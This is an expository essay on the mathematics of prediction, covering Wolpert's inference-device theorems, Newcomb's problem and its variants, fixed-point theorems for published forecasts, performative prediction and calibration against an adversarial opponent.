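Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Wolpert describes a predictor, which he calls an inference device, by two functions on these histories. The setup *X*(*u*) describes how somebody has prepared the device in history *u*, including which question they have given it. The conclusion *Y*(*u*) is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the history, such as whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup *x* that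 guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". That is, in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*, the answer *Y*(*u*) is 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ and −1 otherwise.

Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. To prove it, we let Γ be the device's own answer and ask, "Is your answer no?" A correct answer would require *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies.

Wolpert turns this apparent trick question about the present into one about the future. Suppose a computer has to answer at eleven o'clock. Let *N* be the set of states the universe could be in at noon, under the laws of physics, if the computer's display reads "yes" at eleven. In a classical universe, where two different states never turn into the same one, the universe is in *N* at noon exactly if the computer displayed "yes" at eleven. If somebody asks the computer whether the universe will be outside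 *N* at noon, both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

The theorem needs very few assumptions. It holds in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices that can compute things no ordinary computer can. It holds even if somebody programs the correct answer into the computer beforehand, because the user's conclusion after reading the output still cannot be reliably correct. Ismael's missing data therefore cannot explain the failure. Wolpert's definition also counts a setup as successful if it gives the right answer by accident, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

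But the device has to guarantee correct answers to every question, so one contrived question is enough to defeat it. Wolpert also proves that for any single fact, some device can infer it, and he claims that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense". A demon that could answer everything except questions about its own answers could still forecast the weather extremely well.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices cannot each infer the other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. Suppose one device, Alice, is asked "Is Bob's answer yes?" and the other, Bob, is asked "Is Alice's answer no?" Alice is right only if their answers match, and Bob is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. If the devices weren't distinguishable, there might be no possible history in which they receive these two questions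 together.

Alice is like a predictor, and Bob is like a contrarian agent. The theorem shows that they can't both be sure of succeeding, but it doesn't show which of them will fail.

### Rukavicka's evening at home

Josef Rukavicka condensed the case against Laplace's demon into a one-page note in a mathematics journal. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on a computer science blog, quotes the main part. You ask a device that can predict the future whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, which are your only two options. If it answers "television", you listen to the radio, and if it answers "radio", you watch television. The device is wrong either way, so Laplace's demon cannot exist.

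This is the example of the box with two lights, with a person in place of the box. It relies on three assumptions that Wolpert's first theorem doesn't need: the device answers before the evening, it tells you the answer, and you can then do the opposite. The blog post questions the first and the last. Predicting one day ahead might take longer than a day, and you might forget your plan and watch television anyway. The post also suggests that the argument may be circular, because it assumes that we are free to choose, which is the point in dispute.

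Clifton, a reader of the post, removes the circularity by replacing the person with a simple machine like the box. The objection about speed applies to real computers but not to Laplace's demon, which can calculate without limit. Another reader notes that people can't always do the opposite of what is predicted. If the device tells you that you'll spend the evening helping your daughter move out of a flooded house, you will probably go.

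The important remaining assumption is that the device tells you its answer. Clifton rightly concludes that Rukavicka has shown only that nobody can "make infallible public pronouncements about the future on demand".

### Who learns what before choosing

Game theory separates the effect of intelligence from the effect of information. Suppose an agent chooses red or green and a predictor names a colour. The predictor scores 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't, and the agent tries to minimise this score. The value of the game is the average score when both play as well as they can.

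Suppose neither learns anything about the other's choice in time. If the predictor names red with probability *r* and the agent chooses red with probability *q*, the chance of a match is

*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*).

If the agent tosses a fair coin, *q* is 1/2 and the formula gives 1/2 whatever *r* is, so the predictor cannot do better than 1/2. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, *r* is 1/2 and the formula gives 1/2 whatever *q* is, so the agent cannot push the score lower. The value is therefore 1/2. Likewise, if both stations are equally good for Sherlock Holmes's escape, he can toss a coin, and Moriarty will find him half the time no matter how far ahead either of them can think.

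If the agent sees the named colour before choosing, it always picks the other one, so the value is 0. Tossing a coin doesn't help the predictor, because the agent sees the result of the toss. If the predictor sees the agent's choice first, it names that colour and scores 1 every time.

The derivations of 0 and 1 assume no intelligence beyond the ability to tell two colours apart. The value depends on who has information about whom, not on who acts first. If the predictor seals a card on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday without any clue about what is on it, the value is still 1/2.

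More intelligence helps a player who can use it to calculate what they can't observe. A predictor that can calculate the agent's choice from a brain scan scores 1, just as if it had watched the agent choose. An agent that can calculate what is on the sealed card holds the predictor's score to 0, which is how D defeats H. Either side can block the other's calculation by choosing with a coin toss that the other can't predict. Intelligence also helps against a careless opponent. If an agent chooses red 60% of the time, a predictor that notices the habit and always names red scores 0.6. At most, intelligence can raise a predictor's score from 1/2 to 1, and only if the agent does not learn the prediction in time.

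In a case between full secrecy and full disclosure, the predictor draws its answer at random, and the agent knows the odds but not the result. If the predictor names red with probability 0.7, the agent chooses green, and the colours match 30% of the time. In general, if the predictor names red with probability *r*, the agent chooses the colour the predictor is less likely to name, so the score is the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*. The predictor does best with *r* = 1/2, and the value is 1/2 again. With *n* colours, the value is 1/*n*, because the least likely colour cannot have a probability above 1/*n*.

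The predictor can therefore publish its entire program and do no worse than if it kept everything secret, as long as the random draw stays hidden until the agent has chosen. This is why randomised forecasts are useful over many rounds. In a single round the protection is modest, because a predictor that is right half the time on a question with two answers does no better than a coin flip, though it avoids being wrong every time.

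### Newcomb's problem

In the matching game, the agent wants the predictor to be wrong, but in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, the agent just wants money. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can't see inside B and may take either B alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in B if it predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

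| You take | Predictor expected only B | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who would take both boxes point out that the contents can no longer change and that, whatever they are, taking both pays $1,000 more. People who would take only B point out that those who do so nearly always become millionaires, while those who take both usually get $1,000. The predictor doesn't have to be very good for the second argument to work. If it is right with probability *p* whichever choice you make, taking only B yields *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Taking only B therefore yields more on average once *p* is above 50.05%.

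Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two camps are playing different games. Those who take only B assume that the predictor controls its own accuracy, meaning how likely each prediction is given your choice, and that you control only the choice. Those who take both assume that you choose independently of the prediction, and that the predictor controls only how often it makes each prediction. The two assumptions conflict. For example, if you took both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the prediction, the predictor couldn't be right every time. Nearly any accuracy above chance creates the same conflict, so Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of a perfect predictor a red herring.

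In terms of the matching game, people who take only B act as if the predictor had seen their choice, and people who take both act as if the prediction and the choice carried no information about each other. This explains the disagreement well, but a player who has just had a brain scan can't tell from it which game they are in. *How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* (2025) favours taking both boxes but denies that either choice solves the puzzle, and compares it to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit.

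### Transparent boxes and the predictor's predicament

Now suppose that both boxes are made of glass, so you can see whether the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares, who study decision theory for artificial agents, use cases like this in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares call taking one box rational because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent does with it.

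The glass also makes the predictor reveal its prediction when it fills the box or leaves it empty, much as Scriven's insurance agent does by refusing to cover a driver. A player can therefore make either prediction false by following the rule "take both boxes if the million is there, and take only B if it isn't". If the predictor expected the player to take only B, the player sees the million, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If it expected the player to take both, the player sees that B is empty and takes it alone, giving up $1,000 just to prove the predictor wrong.

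*How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* tells a similar story, "the predictor's predicament", from the predictor's point of view. The predictor is an extremely intelligent AI with a perfect record and a detailed brain scan of the next player. The boxes are opaque, but the player hates AI and has installed spyware that will show him the prediction before he chooses. The predictor learns all this from the scan and cannot warn anyone. It first considers predicting "both", so that the player will take only the empty box and get nothing. Then it realises that its programming requires the best prediction it can make, and that it knows either prediction will be false.

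The predictor knows everything relevant about the player, yet it scores 0 because the player will see its prediction. It still knows that predicting "both" leaves the player with nothing and that predicting "only B" makes him rich. If its programming let it choose a prediction for its effect, it could decide how much the player takes home.

A small change to the rule in the glass version lets the predictor be right again. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* considers a predictor that fills box B if and only if it predicts that you would take only B if you saw it full. This forecast is conditional on one situation, and it has a correct answer for every player with a settled rule. The contrarian player would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves B empty. The player then takes only B and gets nothing. This doesn't falsify the forecast, which was only about what the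 player would do if B were full.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

A player with enough computing power could calculate the prediction instead of reading it with spyware. Contributors to LessWrong call this problem "agent simulates predictor". It is an ordinary Newcomb problem in which the predictor has modest computing power but understands in general terms how the agent thinks. The agent has far more power and can simulate the predictor step by step to learn whether the million is there. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more in either case. The predictor can foresee, without simulating anything, that the agent will take both, so it leaves B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent that reliably took only B would get a million.

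Some contributors think the agent should take both boxes, because the predictor's decision doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Others object that a person could win the million here, and that a theory of rational choice shouldn't leave an agent worse off for being able to calculate more. One proposal is that the agent should choose quickly, without running the simulation, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* observes that in the standard problem, making the predictor believe you'll take one box is very valuable, but to do that you actually have to take one box.

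Vladimir_Nesov tries to turn this into a procedure, using the trick from the halting proof. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take only B, and fills the box only if it finds one. Early in its reasoning, the agent follows the rule that if it proves the predictor expects it to take only B, it takes both boxes. If the predictor's proofs are reliable, the agent can't learn of this prediction early on, because it would then take both boxes and the predictor would have proved something false. The agent may still be able to prove that *if* it takes only B, the predictor will have expected this, and it can act on that immediately. A weak predictor might be able to follow reasoning this short.

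In the comments, cousin_it asks whether the predictor wouldn't simply expect the agent to take both boxes. Wei Dai argues that an agent searching through all proofs up to a certain length would find the one that consists of simulating the predictor. Vladimir_Nesov replies that the agent acts before its search gets that far. Wei Dai also asks how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Vladimir_Nesov concedes that the post doesn't contain a complete decision procedure. The post lists a proof that both sides would behave as intended among its open problems, so the proposal is promising but unfinished.

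The same trick can protect an agent from predicting itself. Suppose an agent compares its options by proving statements such as "if I take only B, I get $1,000,000". If it first proves that it will take both boxes, then "I take only B" is false, and in standard logic any "if" statement that starts from a falsehood is true. It could therefore prove "if I take only B, I get nothing", and take both boxes for that reason. Vladimir_Nesov's remedy is to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. An agent whose proofs are reliable will then never find such a proof before it acts, so it never has to act on the rule.

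A simpler game shows how predictive power can hurt the predictor. It comes from Vladimir Slepnev and appears in a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows that the opponent is a perfect predictor can write 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave both with nothing.

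Writing the higher number can be the better choice even when the opponent is a poor predictor. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers may add up to at most 3, and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. If the opponent predicts correctly with probability *p* and responds as well as it can, writing 2 earns the person 2*p* dollars on average. Writing 1 always earns one dollar, so writing 2 is better on average whenever *p* is above one half.

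One commenter points out that the same thing happens if the person shows their number and leaves the room. The opponent's intelligence has only given it information that the person was happy for it to have. In the matching game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so extra information can never hurt the player who receives it. But in games where both players want to avoid the same bad outcome, information can hurt a player if the other knows they have it. In the number game, an opponent that could convincingly refuse to look would be better off, since the person could no longer count on it to give way. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025) includes this kind of self-blinding among the strategies that make sense when others may be manipulating one's information, along with acting unpredictably, which helps in the matching game.

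### Does a perfect predictor exclude contrarian agents?

Many of these problems assume that the predictor is never wrong. With opaque boxes and no spyware, this rules out players who can work out the prediction and always do the opposite, as well as players who decide by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. It still allows players who want to defy the prediction but never learn what it is.

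With glass boxes and the original rule, the stipulation that the predictor is perfect does exclude the contrarian player, who takes both boxes when the million is there and one when it isn't. Whether the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, the prediction will be wrong. Nothing would stop such a player from entering the room, but a predictor who faced that player could not be perfect.

A related difficulty arises for players who are not contrarian. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers a traveller who never pays. A perfect predictor would never give this traveller a lift, so asking whether it is rational for them to refuse payment in town leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The post suggests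 letting the driver make rare mistakes. If the driver has a random 1-in-10,000 chance of offering a lift regardless of the prediction, some travellers who never pay will reach town, and the question makes sense.

Allowing the driver rare mistakes solves the hitchhiker's problem. The driver can correctly predict that a traveller will never pay, and the only difficulty was that such a traveller could not reach town if the driver was never wrong. Rare mistakes don't help with the contrarian player and the glass boxes, because the predictor is wrong about that player every time. The predictor can then be 99% accurate only on average over many players, at most 1% of whom are contrarian, and that figure doesn't apply to a player known to be contrarian.

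Chris_Leong's *Perfect Predictor* offers a way to keep the predictor perfect. A predictor can work out how an agent would respond to an input describing a situation, even if that situation could never occur, much as a programmer can work out what a program does with a false temperature reading. The predictor can know with certainty that the contrarian player responds "both" to a full box and "one" to an empty box, and it can use those responses to decide what to put in the box. But it can't fill the box according to what the player will actually take, because neither a full box nor an empty one matches the player's response to it.

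## Fixed-point theorems: when a published forecast can still be correct

The predictor can show the contrarian player only a glass box with the million in it or an empty one, and the player defies both predictions. Many public forecasts, though, are numbers, such as a price or a vote share, so a predictor who finds one number too low and another too high can look for a correct one in between. Two 1954 papers, the economists' reply to Morgenstern's pessimism about forecasting, proved that a correct number exists under fairly mild conditions.

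Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market in which producers decide how much to supply based on the price they expect. Suppose an economist expects a glut of wheat and publishes a forecast of a low price. Growers who believe it plant something else, the glut doesn't happen, and the price ends up above the forecast. If the economist publishes a very high price instead, growers plant too much wheat and the price ends up below the forecast. Some forecast between the two should lead growers to plant just enough wheat to make it true.

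The other paper, by Herbert Simon, was about elections. A published poll can help the leading candidate if voters like to back a winner, or the trailing candidate if they sympathise with the underdog. A pollster who corrects the forecast for these reactions changes the reactions, so the forecast seems to need another correction. Simon answered that in principle "there is no vicious circle" (quoted in Velupillai, 2007, *Variations on the Theme of Conning in Mathematical Economics*).

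### The proof

Let *p* be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *f*(*p*) be the outcome that follows. The proof assumes that the outcome always stays between 0 and 1 and that *f* is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps.

The gap between outcome and forecast is *f*(*p*) − *p*. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, so the gap is zero or positive. If the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher, so the gap is zero or negative. A continuous quantity can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. The gap is therefore zero at some forecast, where *f*(*p*) = *p*.

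Simon illustrated this with a drawing that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce. It shows a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. A line drawn from any point on the left edge to any point on the right edge can avoid the diagonal only if it has a gap or leaves the square.

Forecasters often publish several numbers at once, such as the prices of wheat and maize, and each may affect the others. The proof for this case relies on a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer: every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set in *n*-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The lists of *n* forecasts, each between 0 and 1, form such a set. The shape matters because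 a quarter turn leaves the centre of a solid disc fixed but moves every point of a ring.

### An insurer and its burst pipes

Here is an invented example. An insurer publishes the share *P* of insured homes that will claim for burst pipes this winter, and owners who read the figure take precautions. Without a forecast, 20% would claim. Each percentage point in the forecast prevents claims from half a percent of homes, so

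*f*(*P*) = 20% − *P*/2.

If the insurer publishes its private forecast of 20%, only 10% of homes file a claim. The correct public forecast satisfies *P* = 20% − *P*/2, which gives *P* = 13.3%.

The insurer might also reach the correct forecast by trial and error. After publishing 20% and seeing 10%, it could publish 10% the next winter and see 15%, then publish 15% and see 12.5%. The error halves each time. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on such corrections converging. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast prevents claims from 1.5% of homes, until no claims are left. The correct forecast is then 8%, because publishing it prevents claims from 12% of homes and reduces the total from 20% to 8%. But an insurer that starts by publishing 20% sees no claims, publishes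 0% the next winter, sees 20%, and keeps alternating between the two forecasts. The correct forecast still exists, and an insurer that knows the response function can calculate it and publish it the first time.

Now suppose that owners react all at once, with every owner fitting a leak sensor if the forecast is above 10% and none doing so otherwise. With the sensors, 4% of owners claim, and without them 20% do. Any forecast above 10% is therefore too high and any forecast of 10% or less is too low, so no forecast is correct.

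The problem arises because all the owners have the same threshold. Suppose instead their thresholds were spread evenly between 5% and 15%, so that a forecast of 10% persuades half of them and a forecast of 12% persuades 70%. For a forecast *P* in that range, claims in percent are 20 − 1.6(*P* − 5), so a forecast of about 10.8% would be correct. Each owner still either fits a sensor or doesn't, but the total changes gradually as the forecast rises.

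| Insurer publishes | Claims if owners react gradually | Claims if all owners react above 10% | Claims if thresholds range from 5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| 10.8% | 14.6% | 4% | **10.8%** |
| 13.3% | **13.3%** | 4% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 4% |

Institutions that respond to forecasts often apply the same threshold to everyone. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off.

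Perdomo also shows that a predictor can be correct on average despite a jump by choosing between two forecasts at random. Our insurer could publish 10% with probability 0.38 and 10.1% with probability 0.62. Claims and forecasts would then both average about 10.1%. This is not much use to anyone planning for a particular winter, because that winter's forecast will be wrong by either 10 or 6 percentage points.

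### A contrarian agent that reads probabilities

Suppose the predictor types a probability *p* of red into the box with two lights, instead of naming a colour. If the box flashes green whenever *p* is above 1/2 and red otherwise, it behaves like the owners with a shared threshold. The chance of red is 0 after any forecast above 1/2 and 1 after any forecast of 1/2 or less, so no forecast is correct.

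A box with a random number generator could respond smoothly, flashing red with probability 1 − *p* when the forecast probability of red is *p*. A forecast of 70% then leads to a 30% chance of red. The fixed point is 50%, where the forecast is correct but no more informative than a coin toss. A much steeper response can also have a fixed point. Suppose the box always flashes red for forecasts up to 49% and always flashes green for forecasts of 51% or more, with the chance of red falling linearly in between. A forecast of 50% is still correct, but a forecast of 50.5% leads to a 25% chance of red.

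If a box follows fixed rules without any randomness, the chance of red after each forecast is either 0 or 1. A continuous function can't get from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between, so the chance must either be the same for every forecast or jump between 0 and 1. The theorem requires a continuous response, so it doesn't apply to the original contrarian device, even when the predictor may give a probability instead of naming a color.

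Forecasting a probability doesn't help much against a determined human contrarian either. Someone who wants the forecast to be as wrong as possible has no reason to respond to "50%" by tossing a coin, since always choosing red would put the true figure 50 points away from the forecast. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) calls reactions "vicious" when people aim to falsify the forecast, and treats them separately from the reactions of growers or voters, who have other goals.

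### Votes and prices don't vary continuously

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables. Harel illustrates the problem with a town of ten voters and two candidates. A candidate can get 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but never 25%, so the response function can't be continuous. The cosmologist John D. Barrow made the same point in a 1998 letter, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had written that this objection missed the point. Simon defended his position in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

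Aubert and Barrow are right about the mathematics, but the restriction to whole numbers alone adds very little error. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast must be within one vote of the result. This is because, as the forecast rises from no votes to all of them, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and changes by at most two votes at each step. In a city of 100,000 voters, one vote is a thousandth of a percentage point.

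An error of one vote can matter if the forecaster has to name the winner. Suppose eleven voters give Smith five votes if the forecast is six or more, and six votes if it is five or fewer. A forecast of five or six is off by only one vote, but every possible forecast names the wrong winner. Simon's theorem is about vote shares, so it doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can name the right winner.

Aubert also considered the proof redundant, since experience shows that published election forecasts can come true. But past successes don't show whether a correct forecast was possible when pollsters failed, which is the question the theorem addresses.

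Rounding has a similar effect. Voters treat a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%, a point Harel takes from *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (Øfsti and Østerberg, 1982), a critique of Simon's proof. Suppose our first group of homeowners, who react gradually, round the insurer's figure to the nearest whole percent. If the insurer publishes 13.4%, the owners read it as 13%, and 13.5% of them claim. If it publishes 13.5%, they read it as 14%, and 13% claim. No forecast is exactly right, but 13.4% is wrong by only a tenth of a point.

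Large jumps are a bigger problem, and the sociologist Richard Henshel argued that they are common in markets. Shops charge $39.99 because many customers who would pay that much won't pay $40. If so, demand drops suddenly at $40, and a forecast of the price may have no fixed point. Harel concludes that forecasters have to examine each case separately.

Some jumps are harmless. In the sensor example, a forecast of 4% is correct if all owners react to any forecast above 3%, and a forecast of 20% is correct if they react only to forecasts above 25%. A jump can rule out a correct forecast only when it takes the outcome from above the forecast to below it. An upward jump can't do that, so if people do more of something when they hear that others will do it, at least one forecast is correct, however suddenly they react. Cases with no correct forecast arise when many people start reacting against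 the forecast at the same level.

Øfsti and Østerberg think the main difficulty in Simon's proof isn't mathematical, and a close look at its continuity assumption supports them. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem to show that a published forecast can be correct if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Only evidence about people can establish that their reactions do so.

### What the forecaster has to know

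A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast, because the fixed point depends on their degree of belief. If our homeowners react only half as strongly as the insurer assumed, its forecast of 13.3% leads to claims of 16.7%, and the correct forecast would have been 16%.

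Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could already make correct private forecasts. They argued that this requires knowing how people form expectations from information and how they act on those expectations, and that someone who knows this can also work out how people would react to a public forecast. They concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction.

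The answer works for a forecaster with a full theory of the market, but many private forecasts require far less knowledge. The insurer could get its 20% from old claims records without knowing why owners act as they do. If the insurer has never published a forecast, those records contain no reactions to one. It would have to learn the response function separately, and owners might trust it less after each mistake, which would change the function.

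Velupillai objects that the theorem proves a fixed point exists but gives no way to find it. The blog post *Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem is Unstable* (2009) notes the irony that Brouwer's own proof was not constructive, although he founded intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that insists on constructive methods. A way to find the fixed point may not even exist. *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium* (Wong and Richter, 1999) describes an economy in which a computer could calculate every component but could not calculate any equilibrium.

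This matters less for forecasting than it might seem. If the insurer knows its response function, it can test the midpoint of the range from 0% to 100%, keep the half in which the gap changes sign, and repeat. Ten steps narrow the range to less than a tenth of a percentage point. No method this simple works with many variables, but a program can still search for a list of forecasts that very nearly matches the outcomes it would produce, and price forecasts don't need to be exact. Not knowing *f* is a much bigger obstacle, because each test would then take the insurer a whole winter.

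People may also react in ways that nobody could have foreseen. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that no existing technology can stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth in 100 days, and publishes the forecast. An engineer then invents one that can. Harel thinks a correct forecast is impossible in such cases, because nobody can define the response function in advance. A safer conclusion is that nobody can work out a correct forecast, since the physicist might have forecast a miss and been right by luck. Harel also grants that people invent things without a forecast to prompt them, so private forecasts face the same problem.

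### Economies with no correct forecast

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, revisited Grunberg and Modigliani's question with a more general model, in which people trade under uncertainty. A public forecast in this model is a rule for turning data into a prediction, and it is statistically correct if it gives the right probabilities when traders believe it. Jordan found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

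A hypothetical grain market shows how information can cause this kind of failure. Farmers know whether the harvest will be good or bad, while merchants know only the price of grain and a published rule for what each price implies about the harvest. Suppose the rule is based on prices that differ between good and bad years. Merchants can then infer the harvest from the price, and if their buying exactly cancels the difference, the price becomes the same in both years and the rule is wrong. If the rule is instead based on a price that is the same in both years, merchants learn nothing from it and buy the same amount every year. The farmers' own trading then makes the prices differ, so this rule is wrong too.

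Even if everyone in this market responds gradually to prices and beliefs, there is a jump in what the merchants can infer, because they learn everything from even a tiny price difference and nothing when there is none. Splitting votes or prices into finer units would not remove this jump, so Jordan's result limits the theorem in a way that Aubert's doesn't. It shows that a correct forecast can fail to exist, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

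### Contrarians and conformists

Palacio-Vera's model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a crowded road. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani, Palacio-Vera lets people revise their expectations after each mistake.

When two roads are equally good and all drivers are hermits, only 30% of them take road A if they expect it to carry 70% of the traffic. If they correct their whole error, they expect 30% the next day, so 70% take road A, and its share keeps alternating between 30% and 70%. If they correct three-quarters of each error, they expect 40%, then 55%, then 47.5%, and the traffic eventually splits evenly. A forecast of 50% is then correct, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many drivers believed it. The same happens with a mixture of hermits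 and trackers.

Contrarians make forecasting impossible in the rest of the subject, but they make it easier here because Palacio-Vera's hermits defy one another, not the forecaster, and because the forecast only has to be right eventually. If the drivers start out expecting 70% on road A and half-believe a forecast of 50%, they expect 60%, and the forecast is wrong that morning, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani wanted a forecast that would be right the first time. Learning also doesn't always make up for a bad forecast. Palacio-Vera cites a 1964 study of farm prices by K. W. Rothschild, in which the market never reached equilibrium if the public forecasts were imperfect.

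If everyone is a tracker, any forecast that everyone fully believes comes true. If they only partly believe it, the public forecast fails, but the forecaster can still make a correct private one. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of people will cooperate, knows the true figure will be half the announced one, and so privately expects 7/16. Palacio-Vera acknowledges that these results depend on simplifications, including straight-line responses and no thresholds, and we have seen that a threshold can make a large difference.

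### Several correct forecasts

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Suppose that 5% of a bank's depositors withdraw their money if they expect no more than 20% to do so, and 95% withdraw if they expect 80% or more. Between those points, the share who withdraw rises in a straight line with the share expected to. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would then each be correct.

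The forecast of 50% is unstable. If something lowers depositors' expectations to 49%, then 48.5% withdraw, and if they revise their expectations to match, the share keeps falling until it reaches 5%. A slight rise in expectations would instead push the share up to 95%. The forecasts of 5% and 95% are stable, and an analyst whom everyone believes can publish either one and be exactly right, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, even though it saves the bank.

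Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. A predictor can learn how people behave now, or it can steer them towards behaviour that it predicts more accurately. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a clip may display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They treat steering as a question of power, because only an influential predictor can move a whole population. The bank's analyst has this power too, and nobody could tell from the analyst's record whether it had been used.

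Steering can also make a forecast that is not a fixed point more accurate than one that is nearly consistent. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A predictor who says 50% is almost exactly right about the probability but has no idea whether the event will happen. A predictor who says 0% makes the event so unlikely that it happens one time in a hundred. The average squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.01 for the 0% forecast. A forecaster paid for accuracy may therefore avoid a fixed point even when there is exactly one, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) proves.

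A forecaster can choose among the fixed points only if people listen to no other forecaster, because rival forecasts can make each other wrong. If one newspaper forecasts that 5% of the bank's depositors will withdraw and another forecasts 95%, and each convinces half of the depositors, then 50% withdraw and both newspapers are wrong. Without any forecast, whether the bank survives depends on what depositors already expect, perhaps from the last panic.

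## Theorems on long runs of forecasts against an opponent

The fixed-point theorems are about a single published forecast. For a long run of forecasts, the usual standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 30% to each of many events, and in the long run 30% of them happen.

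To measure calibration after *T* days of rain forecasts, we group the days by forecast. If the forecast was *p* on *n*(*p*) days, and it rained on a share *r*(*p*) of those days, the calibration error is

*K* = Σ (*n*(*p*)/*T*) × |*r*(*p*) − *p*|,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts made. A forecaster is calibrated if *K* approaches zero as *T* grows. The theorems deal with the worst case, in which an opponent controls the rain and wants the forecaster to fail.

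### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule must assign probability 1 to turning out to be calibrated. He doubted that any set of beliefs could guarantee calibration whatever happened, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out using a response function with no fixed point. After a forecast *x* of up to 1/2, the chance of rain is *x* + 1/2, and after a higher forecast it is 1 − *x*. It therefore rains on about 70% of days when the forecast is 20%, and on about 30% of days when the forecast is 70%.

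In a comment on Oakes's paper, Dawid gave a simpler rule, under which it rains exactly when the stated probability is below 0.5. This is the rule used by the box with two lights that reads probabilities, applied day after day. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

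Suppose the forecaster learns from experience with a formula of Laplace's, which adds one to the number of rainy days so far and divides by the number of days so far plus two. The first ten days go like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 44% | 50% | 45% |
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

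The average forecast over the ten days is 46%, close to the 50% of days on which it rains. But it rains on none of the five days with a forecast of 50% and on all of the other five, when the average forecast is 41%.

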